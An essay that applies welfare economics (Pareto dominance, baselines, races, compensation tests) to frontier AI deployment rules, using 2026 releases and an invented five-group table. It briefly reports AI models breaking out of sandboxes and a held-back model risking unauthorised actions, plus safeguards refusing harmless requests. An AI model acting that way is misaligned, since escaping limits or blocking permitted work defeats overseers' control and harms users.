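# How to compare rules for deploying frontier AI when no rule benefits everyone

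## Deployment rules, the people they affect and a worked example

Frontier AI systems are those among the most advanced of their generation (Exame, *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas*, 2026). In 2026 the term covers the strongest language models of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. These models write software, work through mathematics and carry out long office tasks with little supervision.

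A deployment rule determines whether, when, to whom and on what conditions an advanced AI system becomes available. A company that has trained such a system can keep it in-house, sell it to a few vetted customers, sell it to everyone with some functions switched off, or sell the full system to anyone who pays. Companies mostly write their own deployment rules, but governments can also impose them.

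Nearly every deployment rule leaves somebody worse off than another rule would. If a company restricts a system that is good at biology, patients may wait longer for treatments, but if it sells the system without restrictions, some office workers may lose their jobs to it. Welfare economists, moral philosophers and government analysts have worked on how to rank options when people's interests conflict, but their criteria can produce different rankings even when everybody accepts the same facts.

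### Release decisions in 2026

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows how detailed a deployment rule can be. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, which ties stronger capabilities to stronger protections. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it built up safeguards, which it then judged good enough.

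The release began two days later. According to the launch announcement quoted in *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026), a limited set of organisations would get access first, followed over the following days by paying ChatGPT customers and software developers. The advanced cybersecurity functions had a slower schedule. OpenAI planned to give these first to a small group of testers, then widen access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work. Accounts that looked risky to OpenAI would get a version that refuses more requests. So a bank, a student and a security researcher each got something different, at different times.

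OpenAI repeated the pattern with GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, a small group of vetted customers got it on 5 November, and other approved customers were to follow in the following weeks.

Anthropic instead releases one model under two names. Its *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, both from September, as two configurations with identical weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Fable is for general use and blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those blocks for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic offers two configurations because the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. It judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background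 make a known chemical or biological weapon, but not that it could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next pair on 9 November, again with Fable for all users and Mythos for organisations that apply and qualify. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that when Fable blocks a request, an older Claude model answers instead, Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity and Opus 5 on biology. Anthropic reports about 55% fewer blocks in early testing than with Fable 5.1, and says that the protection is as robust as before.

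The third decision was to release nothing. On 28 September OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra. The Associated Press report *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised actions. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1. About seven weeks after the announcement, it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

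A company can withhold a model from the public and still use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes three stages: research in closed-off test environments; internal deployment, where employees use a model for practical work; and external deployment, where outsiders get it. A model has to pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next, so it may stop at internal deployment. In late November, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the news site Axios that some unreleased models may never reach the public, and that one option under discussion was to keep future frontier models inside the laboratories. Exame, which relayed the report, adds that neither company had announced a general halt to releases, and that Anthropic does not think keeping a system in-house removes the risks.

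*Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions in passing that government directives have already led to the withdrawal of earlier Fable and Mythos models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to make that kind of power permanent. In an essay on 30 November, he proposed a US federal law that would require outside testing of frontier models and let a regulator ban the release of any that proves too dangerous, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026). In the same essay, he postponed the first stage of training for Anthropic's next flagship model by at least six weeks. This is a rule about training, but it also delays every later stage, including deployment.

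### Who gains and who loses

These rules affect patients through the researchers who work on their diseases. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks. A laboratory outside Anthropic's verification programme therefore has to use a weaker model for that work. The difference may matter, since Mythos 5.1 led on most of the life-science tests that Anthropic ran or had partners run, including protein design and organic chemistry. No one knows how many months longer patients wait as a result, because a high score on a protein benchmark doesn't show how much sooner a drug would be ready.

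For workers, the effect of a release depends on whether the system does their job or helps them do it. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, lists data analysis, customer service, translation, software development and document review among the tasks that AI can now do partly or entirely. He adds that the workers most at risk may be those competing with others who have learned to use AI well. If he is right, a staged release can hurt a translator whose rivals get the system first, even if no employer replaces anybody with AI. He reasons from economic theory and doesn't estimate how many people would lose.

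The effects of a deployment rule also depend on where people are. At its launch in September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of organisations in the United States, tbreak reported. A hospital or software firm elsewhere couldn't use the less restricted model, while American competitors could. But people can benefit from a model without having access to it. CNA reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has begun to release fixes. Those fixes also protect Firefox users in countries where nobody can buy the model.

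Ordinary users mostly experience deployment rules as delays or nuisances. Astra's staggered release frustrated many of them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. OpenAI had also warned that its safety checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to cybersecurity. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it said its safeguards were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, and conceded that some of the requests they caught were harmless. The inconvenience to each person is small, but it affects a very large number of people.

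Users and the wider public also carry much of the danger. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in three anonymous rounds, showing them one another's reasons between rounds. The panel judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI's risks, and gave the most responsibility for dealing with those risks to developers and to governments and other regulators. These are opinions rather than measurements, but they suggest a reason to be wary of letting the people who write the rule also decide what counts as a good one.

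Deployment rules also affect the owners and staff of AI companies. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to UA.News, and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion that month. These figures don't measure the value of a single release, but a rule that delays or reduces sales puts a lot of money at stake. Staff who hold shares gain and lose along with the owners. Delays also change the work staff do. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from building capabilities to safety, security and compliance work, and more than 100 other employees are to follow.

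### The example

This example for comparing criteria is invented, because nobody knows how much each group gained or lost from real releases. Suppose a company has finished a frontier system and four deployment rules are under consideration. The choice affects five groups of equal size, and everyone within a group fares equally well, so each group can be treated as one person. The numbers are welfare levels, which measure how well a person's life goes overall, including health, income, security and everything else that matters to that life.

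| Deployment rule | Ill | Workers | Excluded | Users | Owners |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hold (the baseline) | 20 | 50 | 30 | 60 | 80 |
| Staged access | 31 | 50 | 27 | 62 | 100 |
| Release with levy | 34 | 44 | 36 | 66 | 95 |
| Open release | 40 | 30 | 28 | 70 | 132 |

The numbers are made up to show where the criteria differ, including criteria that would agree in an easier case. They are not estimates of what any release has done or would do. The table also treats every outcome as certain, although some real rules carry a risk of catastrophe.

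Under Hold, nobody outside the company uses the system. The ill are worst off, at 20, and the owners are best off, at 80.

Under staged access, the company first serves vetted organisations in a few countries, including medical researchers, and gives the public there a limited version. The ill rise to 31 and the owners to 100. The workers stay at 50 because too few employers have the full system to replace anyone. The excluded, who live in countries without early access, fall from 30 to 27 because foreign competitors have the system and they don't.

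Release with levy opens sales to everyone and charges the company a levy on what it earns. The money pays for access and public services in the poorer countries and makes up only part of what displaced workers lose, so the workers end at 44. The excluded do better than under any other rule, at 36. The owners get 95, a little less than under staged access, because the levy takes more than the wider market brings in.

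Open release lets anyone buy access to the system, with no vetting, stages or levy. The company keeps the weights and charges for use, which brings the owners to 132. The ill and the users also do best under this rule. The workers fall to 30, and the excluded end at 28 because they lose more in export work to the system than they gain as its customers.

Staged access and Hold both resemble decisions made in 2026, but the levy does not, as neither OpenAI nor Anthropic attached one to the releases described above.

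### What the numbers take for granted

Some statements about the table require few assumptions. "An ill person is better off at 31 than at 20" compares two outcomes for the same person. Multiplying all the owners' numbers by ten would not change how the owners rank the four rules.

Most criteria also require comparing welfare between groups. We can say that staged access helps the ill more than the users (a gain of 11 against a gain of 2) only if a unit of welfare means the same for both groups. To say that the ill are worse off than the workers, we also need their welfare levels to be on the same scale. The first assumption can hold without the second. Adding 100 to every number in the ill column leaves each gain and loss the same size, but changes the ill from the worst-off group under Hold to the best-off.

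Rough comparisons of how well off different people are look defensible when the differences are large, as between 20 and 80, but a difference between 27 and 28 is much harder to believe in. People make such comparisons constantly, and not at random. A nurse who treats the patient in greater pain first is making one, and so is a legislator who votes for disability benefits. Sceptics object that nobody has access to two minds at once, and that people's reports about their own lives are an unreliable guide. Someone who has been ill for twenty years may have learned to be content with little, and so may give the same answer as a healthy person with higher hopes. The example assumes full comparability despite these doubts, because many criteria cannot be applied without it. A criterion that requires less comparability has an advantage for that reason.

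The baseline is the state of affairs against which gains and losses are measured. In the example, it is Hold. Changing the baseline does not change the numbers in the table, but it does change what counts as a gain or a loss. With Hold as the baseline, open release leaves each worker 20 worse off. With open release as the baseline, Hold leaves each worker 20 better off and each ill person 20 worse off. The choice of baseline therefore matters for any criterion that depends on winners, losers, harm or compensation, but not for criteria that use only welfare levels.

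Expert judgements in the survey by Saeri and colleagues show the same thing. The survey's business-as-usual scenario assumes that organisations and governments carry on as they are, with no further measures against AI risks. In that scenario, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. With practical countermeasures, five kinds of risk stayed above 10%. Someone who starts from business as usual will see the countermeasures as a benefit to the public, while someone who thinks the public is owed them will see their absence as a harm.

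Hold is a natural baseline because it describes everyone's position before the company acts, but it is open to at least two objections. The ill could say that once a system exists that would help them, withholding it is a decision like any other, and their 20 is a result of that decision. The company could say that Hold is unrealistic because a rival will soon sell something similar, and the workers will fall to 30 whatever the company does. Both objections have some force, though the second depends on how close the rivals are, and in 2026 the gap was often a matter of weeks. Hold remains the baseline below, and no rule in the table lifts all five groups above it.

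## The demand that everyone benefit, and why it ranks so little

One response to the example is to reject all three release rules because each makes somebody worse off than Hold does. On this view, the company should keep the system to itself until it finds a rule that benefits everyone. Some statements by AI companies and philosophers seem to support this. Economists have precise versions of the demand that everyone benefit, and some are much stricter than others.

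### Pareto dominance

These versions go back to the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923). One rule weakly Pareto-dominates another if nobody is worse off under it and at least one person is better off. It strongly dominates the other if everyone is better off. If wᵢ(A) is person i's welfare under rule A, then A weakly dominates B when wᵢ(A) ≥ wᵢ(B) for every person and wᵢ(A) > wᵢ(B) for at least one. A strongly dominates B when wᵢ(A) > wᵢ(B) for every person.

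A move to a weakly dominant rule is a Pareto improvement. The benefit-to-all standard is stricter, requiring strong dominance over the baseline. The two differ when a change leaves some people where they were. If staged access kept the excluded at 30 instead of lowering them to 27, it would be a Pareto improvement on Hold but would still fail the benefit-to-all standard, because the workers and the excluded would gain nothing.

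The Pareto frontier is the set of options that no other available option weakly dominates. Economists call these options efficient. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (Savva, Lombardi and Jain, 2026) also uses a looser notion, weak Pareto efficiency, which excludes an outcome only if everyone prefers the same alternative. The paper calls this the mildest efficiency requirement.

An efficient procedure can be grossly unfair. For example, a procedure that always gives the owners their favourite rule selects open release, and this is efficient because any change from there would make the owners worse off. Savva and colleagues study people who act to serve one another's interests and who may rank the outcomes in any strict order. They prove that the only weakly efficient procedures an institution can reliably put into practice for these people are dictatorships, in which one fixed person's favourite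 always wins.

The four rules in the example form six pairs.

| Change | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Hold to staged access | Ill, users, owners | Excluded |
| Hold to release with levy | Ill, excluded, users, owners | Workers |
| Hold to open release | Ill, users, owners | Workers, excluded |
| Staged access to release with levy | Ill, excluded, users | Workers, owners |
| Staged access to open release | Ill, excluded, users, owners | Workers |
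| Release with levy to open release | Ill, users, owners | Workers, excluded |

Switching from any of the four rules to any other makes someone worse off. Pareto dominance therefore ranks none of the pairs, and all four rules are on the Pareto frontier.

Different numbers might have produced a ranking or two, but a ranking quickly becomes less likely as the number of people grows. Suppose each person is equally likely to do better under either of two rules, independently of everyone else. The chance that n people all do better under the same rule is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is one in 16 for five people and about one in half a million for twenty. Real interests are correlated, since a good treatment for a common disease helps millions of people at once. But a frontier release affects billions, and even one person who does better under the other rule prevents a ranking.

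Pareto dominance is still useful for discarding badly designed rules. If officials wasted half the levy, the excluded and the workers would be worse off and nobody would be better off. The well-run levy would dominate the wasteful one, and we could choose between them without a theory of justice.

### Promises to benefit everyone

In its Charter, OpenAI states that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI also commits to using any influence it gets over AGI's deployment to ensure that the deployment is "for the benefit of all". It describes its primary fiduciary duty, the kind a trustee owes to a beneficiary, as owed to humanity.

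"All of humanity" can mean each human being or humanity taken together. A vaccine benefits humanity in the second sense even if a few people react badly to it. Only the first reading gives the benefit-to-all standard, and OpenAI doesn't say which it intends. It also doesn't name a baseline against which to judge whether people are better off.

OpenAI's later statements contain both readings. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wants a future where everyone can have an excellent life, and also expects "society as a whole" to benefit from AI. He can imagine periods when OpenAI would have to trade some user empowerment for more resilience against AI's dangers. Users who lost access then might well be worse off, at least for a time.

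In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) promise to distribute the benefits "as widely as possible". This is weaker than a promise to reach everyone, which may not be possible. They compare AI to electricity, whose benefits reached many people unevenly. They also want everyone to have a personal AGI and an opportunity for a meaningful share of the prosperity, but a translator could have both and still earn less than before.

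According to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, the company's 2023 mission statement described AI that "safely benefits humanity", but the tax form covering 2024 omitted "safely". The Charter still commits OpenAI to safety research, so the deletion may not mean much in practice. But anyone who takes benefit to all seriously has to count danger as a harm, because a person who faces a new risk of death is worse off in prospect even if nothing happens.

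The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "common good principle" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It holds that people should develop superintelligence (general AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive abilities) only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. The principle restricts the purpose of development. A project could sincerely aim to benefit everyone, do a great deal of good, and still leave some people worse off.

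### A claim based on shared risk

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) argue that if AI goes well, fairness entitles even people who had no part in building it to a share of the benefits commensurate with the risk they bore. They assume that superintelligence may arrive this century and that the transition carries some risk of human extinction. Everyone alive bears that risk, including people who never agreed to it. Their example is a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI.

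They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the risks that others impose on them, especially where compensation after the harm is impossible. Extinction is the extreme case, since nobody would be left to pay or be paid, so any compensation has to come in the futures where the danger passes. Bostrom and colleagues also warn against applying the principle too broadly. Making innovators pay for every risk they impose on others, without crediting them for the benefits they bring to others, might create worse incentives than ignoring both.

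They address their argument to people who already give fairness some weight, and they don't defend a particular theory of justice. They argue that these people should give more weight to sharing the benefits than they would in ordinary policy, because the risk is so widespread. They list benefit-sharing as one consideration among several, next to safety and speedy progress, and don't reject a proposal just because it lacks it.

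A person can also receive a share of the benefits without gaining overall. Under release with levy, the workers get a share of the levy but still end up worse off than under Hold. The rule could therefore satisfy Bostrom and colleagues, but it fails the benefit-to-all standard.

Bostrom and colleagues give no formula for how big a share would be "commensurate". One candidate is the gain that leaves a person no worse off on average. Suppose a launch has a 2% chance of killing everyone, and count death as zero. If the launch goes well, an excluded person whose welfare is now 30 would have to reach 30/0.98, or about 30.6, and an owner at 80 would have to reach about 81.6. The owner would need a gain of about 1.6 and the excluded person only 0.6, because the owner has more to lose. Few people who worry about the girl in Azerbaijan will find this attractive, which suggests that the argument needs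 a further view about who should get how much.

Sharing gets easier if AI makes the world very rich. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5% of world output could give every human being $40,000 a year, plus excellent healthcare and other services, if the world economy grew to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size (about six doublings). They argue that in such a world, whether a rich state gives anything at all matters much more than whether it gives away 1% or 10% of its income. This is a good reason to agree early on the principle of sharing, but it doesn't help much with a release in 2026, when there is far less to share.

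Bostrom and colleagues add two considerations that don't depend on risk to life, one of which is continuity. A transition to superintelligence could concentrate wealth and power in fewer hands, for example if income shifts from wages to capital or whoever gets there first gains a decisive advantage. It could also make people's present wealth a poor predictor of their future wealth. Anyone who dislikes such shifts or expects to lose from them has a reason to prefer a path that keeps them small and keeps institutions working.

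The levy does best on continuity among the release rules, if we apply the idea roughly to the example and use welfare in place of wealth and power. The gap between the best-off and the worst-off group is 60 under Hold, 61 under release with levy, 73 under staged access and 104 under open release. The levy also keeps the groups in the same order as Hold. Open release moves the ill from last place to third, above the workers and the excluded. Most people would welcome that move, and the people at the bottom have the least to gain from keeping the order as it is. These are reasons not to treat continuity as valuable in every case.

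The remaining consideration is that sharing provides insurance. Nobody knows for certain who will build superintelligence first, and extra wealth is worth less to people the more they already have, so most parties would expect to gain from an agreement that the winner will share. Suppose two countries have equal chances, the winner will have 100 units of wealth and the loser 4, and each values wealth at its square root. Without an agreement, each expects a value of (10 + 2)/2 = 6. If they agree to split the total evenly, each gets 52 units, which is worth about 7.2. Bostrom and colleagues make the same point about power, arguing that most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives.

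Such an agreement can benefit everyone in advance, even though the winner will later regret signing it. But it gets harder to reach as the winner becomes easier to predict. In the same example, a country with an 80% chance of winning expects 8.4 without an agreement and would refuse the even split. It might still accept 75 for itself and 29 for the other, which is better for both than having no agreement. A country certain of winning would have no selfish reason to accept less than 100.

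### Should anyone have a veto?

Under the Pareto principle, we should make a change if everyone gains from it. This is easily confused with the benefit-to-all standard, under which we should make a change only if everyone gains from it. The Pareto principle is very hard to reject, except perhaps when people agree only because they hold conflicting beliefs about the risks. If everyone does better under one of two rules, it's hard to see on whose behalf we could choose the other. But this appeal to unanimity doesn't support the benefit-to-all standard, which also forbids changes on which people's interests differ.

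The best argument for the stricter standard is about consent. The workers can object that nobody asked them to give up their income so that others could have better medicine or higher dividends. A company has no obvious authority to make that trade for them. If everyone gains, this objection no longer applies, because each person has their own reason to accept the rule.

The demand that everyone benefit is a limited form of consent, because the company still hasn't asked anyone. A patient can refuse an operation that would do her good, and a town can reasonably refuse a technology that would make it richer. People can also consent to a loss, as when well-paid people vote for taxes that will cost them money.

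The standard also has the practical advantage that we only need to know whether each person does better or worse than the baseline, which avoids most of the doubts about comparing welfare between people. Measurement errors can still affect the result. An excluded group that appears to fall from 30 to 27 might really have stayed at 30, which would change whether the rule counts as harming anyone.

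The serious drawback to this advantage is that the size of a loss doesn't matter. Staged access fails because the excluded lose 3, although the ill rise from 20 to 31. It would also fail if only one person lost a hundredth of a point. Anyone whose agreement is required can also demand a large payment for a small loss. Defenders can reply that the winners should pay the losers, but the money might not be enough or might never arrive.

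The standard also favours whatever is already in place. With Hold as the baseline, it forbids every release. But if the company had already released the system openly, even for no good reason, the standard would forbid every restriction, because the ill, the users and the owners would all lose by one. If staged access or the levy were the baseline, it would likewise forbid any change, because each alternative would make someone worse off.

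### When the alternative is a race

Suppose the company is right that Hold is an unrealistic baseline, because several developers are close to finishing similar systems and will rush to release them unless an agreement or regulation stops them. This unregulated race would leave the ill at 25, the workers at 28, the excluded at 20, the users at 55 and the owners at 90. These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented. Hold would then require a law, treaty or other measure that binds every developer.

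The next table shows how far each group ends up above or below the race.

| Deployment rule | Ill | Workers | Excluded | Users | Owners |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hold | −5 | +22 | +10 | +5 | −10 |
| Staged access | +6 | +22 | +7 | +7 | +10 |
| Release with levy | +9 | +16 | +16 | +11 | +5 |
| Open release | +15 | +2 | +8 | +15 | +42 |

Staged access, the levy and open release now all benefit everyone. Hold, the refusal to release, does not, because the ill go without whatever treatments the race would have brought them and the owners lose their sales. The standard previously ruled out every release and now rules out only Hold, but it still doesn't rank the three release rules against one another.

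Whether open release benefits workers depends on the baseline. They end at 30, which is 20 lower than under Hold and 2 higher than in the race. Compared with the race, every other group gains more than workers do, and the gap between workers and owners widens from 62 to 102. A company could truthfully say that open release benefits every group compared with what would have happened otherwise, but a worker who is 20 points worse off than last year could reasonably find that claim insulting.

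Whether the race is the right baseline is partly a factual question. The company has an interest in believing that its rivals are close behind, so outsiders should want evidence that they are.

The choice of baseline also depends on who is responsible for the race. A mugger who takes half your money when he could have taken all of it hasn't done you a favour. Similarly, a developer that is helping to drive the race can't take much credit for a release that is less harmful than the race. A late entrant, or a government trying to restrain companies it doesn't control, has a much better claim to use the race as its baseline. So two parties could agree on every forecast and still use different baselines. The race numbers can also serve as the disagreement point in negotiations, which is what each side can fall back on if talks fail, whether or not it deserves it.

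### Restraint and regulation that benefit every developer

A race can also leave its participants worse off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But Savva and colleagues note in their introduction that when both defect, both end up strictly worse off than if they had cooperated. If AI development has this structure, mutual restraint could be a Pareto improvement for the companies.

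Dasdan (2025) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that universal restraint Pareto-dominates universal acceleration. He reasons that if all developers slowed down together, they would keep their relative positions, the risks would fall, governance would have time to catch up, and the benefits of AI would still arrive. Yet each developer has a reason to accelerate whatever the others do, because it gains a lead if they hold back and avoids falling behind if they don't.

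Dasdan gives three replies to the objection that a developer who expects to win might prefer the race: a catastrophe would hit the winner as well, nobody can be sure of winning, and rivals may soon copy or rediscover whatever gave the winner its lead. To show that winning is uncertain, he cites DeepSeek, which reached frontier-level reasoning in early 2025 with far fewer resources than its competitors.

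These replies work only if the danger is large enough. Suppose restraint is worth 80 to a developer, winning the race 200, losing it 20 and a catastrophe 0. A developer with an even chance of winning expects 110 from a race without a catastrophe, so it should prefer restraint only if it puts the chance of catastrophe above about 27%. A developer with a 10% chance of winning expects 38 even from a safe race, so it should prefer restraint anyway. The claim about "all developers" therefore depends on how likely the leaders think a catastrophe is and on their chances of winning.

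Dasdan accepts much of this. He says his argument requires the catastrophic risks to be probable and severe enough to outweigh the prize, and weakens if developers ignore those risks. He adds that racing developers would still waste money on duplicated research and bidding wars for staff. That's plausible, but the leader would gain from restraint only if the waste exceeded its expected winnings. His paper, a preliminary draft written with the help of AI tools, supports the claim with general reasons rather than measured payoffs.

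The result also depends on what restraint means. Dasdan means slower development, thorough testing and waiting for governance, with the benefits still to come. In the example, this looks more like staged access than Hold, and staged access leaves all five groups better off than the race does. If restraint instead means Hold, which keeps the system from the public indefinitely, the owners fall from 90 to 80 and the ill from 25 to 20. Only the owners' loss would refute the claim about developers, since patients aren't developers.

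Dasdan counts AI companies, universities, nations and open-source communities as the players. He includes the wider public when he describes the risks of the race, but his comparison has no separate payoff for people waiting for a treatment or for customers. An agreement among sellers can benefit every seller because it harms buyers. When discussing working hours, Dasdan notes that firms able to coordinate on labour practices could also coordinate on prices.

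OpenAI's recent statements give reasons both for and against restraint. Altman and Pachocki think the incentives of commercial and national competition are hard to escape, and want an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when needed. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI also credits competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. If OpenAI is right about these benefits, restraint has drawbacks for the public that a comparison among developers leaves out.

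Regulation could also benefit the firms that have to obey it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a game between a "generalist", which builds a general-purpose model, and a "specialist", which adapts it for a particular use. A regulator first announces minimum safety levels for one or both firms. The firms agree on how to divide the revenue, the generalist chooses how much safety to build in, and the specialist can then add more. If either firm walks away, both get nothing.

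In the simplest version, safety is the product's only attribute, and revenue rises with it. If the generalist brings safety to b₀ and the specialist raises it to b₁, their payoffs are:

- generalist: δrb₁ − c₀b₀²
- specialist: (1 − δ)rb₁ − c₁(b₁ − b₀)²

Here r is the revenue per unit of safety, δ is the generalist's share, and c₀ and c₁ determine how expensive safety is for each firm.

A numerical case shows the mechanism. Let r = 2 and c₀ = c₁ = 1, and fix an even split of the revenue.

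| Regulation | Generalist's safety level | Final safety level | Generalist's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Minimum of 0.9 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Minimum of 1 for the generalist and 2 for the specialist | 1 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without regulation, each firm adds 0.5 to the product's safety, which reaches 1.0. Setting a minimum of 0.9 for the specialist makes the final product less safe, even though the product already exceeded that level. The generalist can stop investing altogether and shift its costs onto the specialist, because the law forces the specialist to make up the difference. The specialist still earns slightly more than nothing, so it stays in the market.

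With minimums on both firms, the generalist can't do this. Each firm had been spending less on safety than was best for the two together, because it paid the full cost of its own effort but received only half of the extra revenue. The law commits both to spending more, which gives each a higher payoff. Laufer and colleagues find that weak regulation of specialists alone backfires across a wide range of settings, provided that without regulation the generalist would invest something in safety and the specialist would make a profit. In a simulation that had one generalist and three specialists and included performance as well as safety, regulating only the specialists lowered safety in two of the three areas of use. Regulating the generalist as well avoided this.

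Both firms gain partly because customers in the model pay for safety. If customers can't observe safety, or if the people in danger never buy the product, extra safety may bring in little revenue, and the same law could leave the firms worse off.

Only the two firms have payoffs in this game. Laufer and colleagues represent every kind of harm to the public, from bias to unemployment, by a single safety number. A higher number is presumably good for the public, but it doesn't show whether the ill wait longer, whether the workers keep their jobs, or whether the excluded can afford the product. In the five-group example, both firms would belong to the owners, so regulation could benefit every player in the game without the other four groups having any say.

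## Compensation tests, and compensation that is paid

Compared with Hold, open release leaves the workers 20 points worse off and the excluded 2 points worse off, but it leaves the ill 20 points better off, the users 10 and the owners 52. The winners gain 82 points in total and the losers lose 22. If welfare could be transferred between groups one for one, the winners could compensate the losers in full and still keep 60 points.

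Under a compensation test, that is enough to make open release an improvement on Hold, because the winners only have to be able to compensate the losers. Most of the argument about these tests is about the difference between being able to pay and actually paying.

### The tests of Kaldor, Hicks and Scitovsky

Compensation tests came out of a dispute over whether economists can recommend policies. In 1846 Britain repealed the Corn Laws, its duties on imported grain, at the landlords' expense. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, Roy Harrod argued in 1938 that economists could call the repeal a gain for the whole community only if they treated everyone affected as equal in some sense. Lionel Robbins thought they had no justification for doing that. According to HET Website's *The Paretian System*, Harrod replied that economists would then have no advice to give, since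 almost every policy leaves someone worse off.

Nicholas Kaldor proposed a compensation test in 1939 for comparing options when none benefits everyone, and John Hicks and Tibor Scitovsky soon added their own tests. To define these tests, let R(A) be the set of all outcomes people could reach from option A by redistributing what A provides.

- Kaldor's test: A beats B if some outcome in R(A) Pareto-dominates B. The winners could compensate the losers for the move to A.
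- Hicks's test: A beats B if no outcome in R(B) Pareto-dominates A. The losers could not bribe the winners to stay at B.
- Scitovsky's double test: A beats B if it passes both Kaldor's test and Hicks's.

If welfare can be transferred one for one, all of these tests amount to comparing total welfare. The totals are 240 for Hold, 270 for staged access, 275 for release with levy and 300 for open release. The tests therefore rank open release first, followed by release with levy, staged access and Hold. This ranking settles all six pairwise comparisons, none of which Pareto dominance could settle.

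But one-for-one transfers depend on comparing welfare between people, which Kaldor and Hicks wanted to avoid. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, likened people's preferences to thermometers that work on different principles. Combining the readings requires choosing weights, and he saw no reason to prefer any set of weights, even equal ones. In the original tests, people therefore hand over goods or money, and each person judges only their own position.

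### Two options that beat each other

Scitovsky noticed in 1941 that Kaldor's test can contradict itself once people trade actual goods. Suppose there are two people and two goods, a and b, and each person prefers one unit of each good to two units of either.

| State | Person 1 has | Person 2 has |
|---|---|---|
| X | two units of a | one unit of b |
| Y | one unit of a | two units of b |

In a move from Y to X, person 1 gains a unit of a and can hand it to person 2. Person 1 then has one unit of a, as in Y, and person 2 has one unit each of a and b, which is better than the two units of b they have in Y, so X passes Kaldor's test against Y.

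Now start from X and move to Y. Person 2 gains a unit of b and can hand it to person 1. Person 2 then has one unit of b, as in X, and person 1 has one of each, which is better than two of a. Y passes against X as well. (If the goods are divisible, whoever pays can keep a sliver, and both people come out ahead.)

This happens because the two states contain different goods, and how much those goods are worth depends on who has them. HET Website illustrates the reversal with a change in what an economy can produce. A powerful AI system also changes what an economy can produce, so the reversal could well arise for real deployment rules, though it can't arise in the example with one-for-one transfers.

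Under Scitovsky's double test neither state wins, which removes the contradiction but leaves the pair unranked. William Gorman showed in 1955 that, under this test, one option can beat a second, and the second a third, without the first beating the third. A company comparing four rules could find that open release beats the levy and the levy beats staged access, but get no verdict on open release against staged access. Paul Samuelson's stricter test of 1950 avoids this problem. For A to beat B, it requires, roughly, that for every way of dividing the proceeds of B, some division of the proceeds of A would be better for everyone. HET Website calls this highly restrictive, since it rules out many ordinary comparisons.

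### Willingness to pay

In practice economists measure gains and losses in money. A winner's gain is the most that person would pay for the change, and a loser's loss is the least that person would accept to put up with it. Hicks measured the loss from closing a firm by the payments that would leave its customers and producers as well off as before. Official cost-benefit analysis works on much the same principle.

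But what people would pay depends on what they have. Suppose that for one point of welfare the ill and the excluded would pay $500 each, the workers and the users $1,000, and the owners $5,000. Switching from staged access to the levy gives the ill 3 points, the excluded 9 and the users 4, which together are worth $10,000. The workers lose 6 points and the owners 5, which together are worth $31,000. The switch therefore fails the compensation test by $21,000, although it adds 16 points of welfare and takes away only 11.

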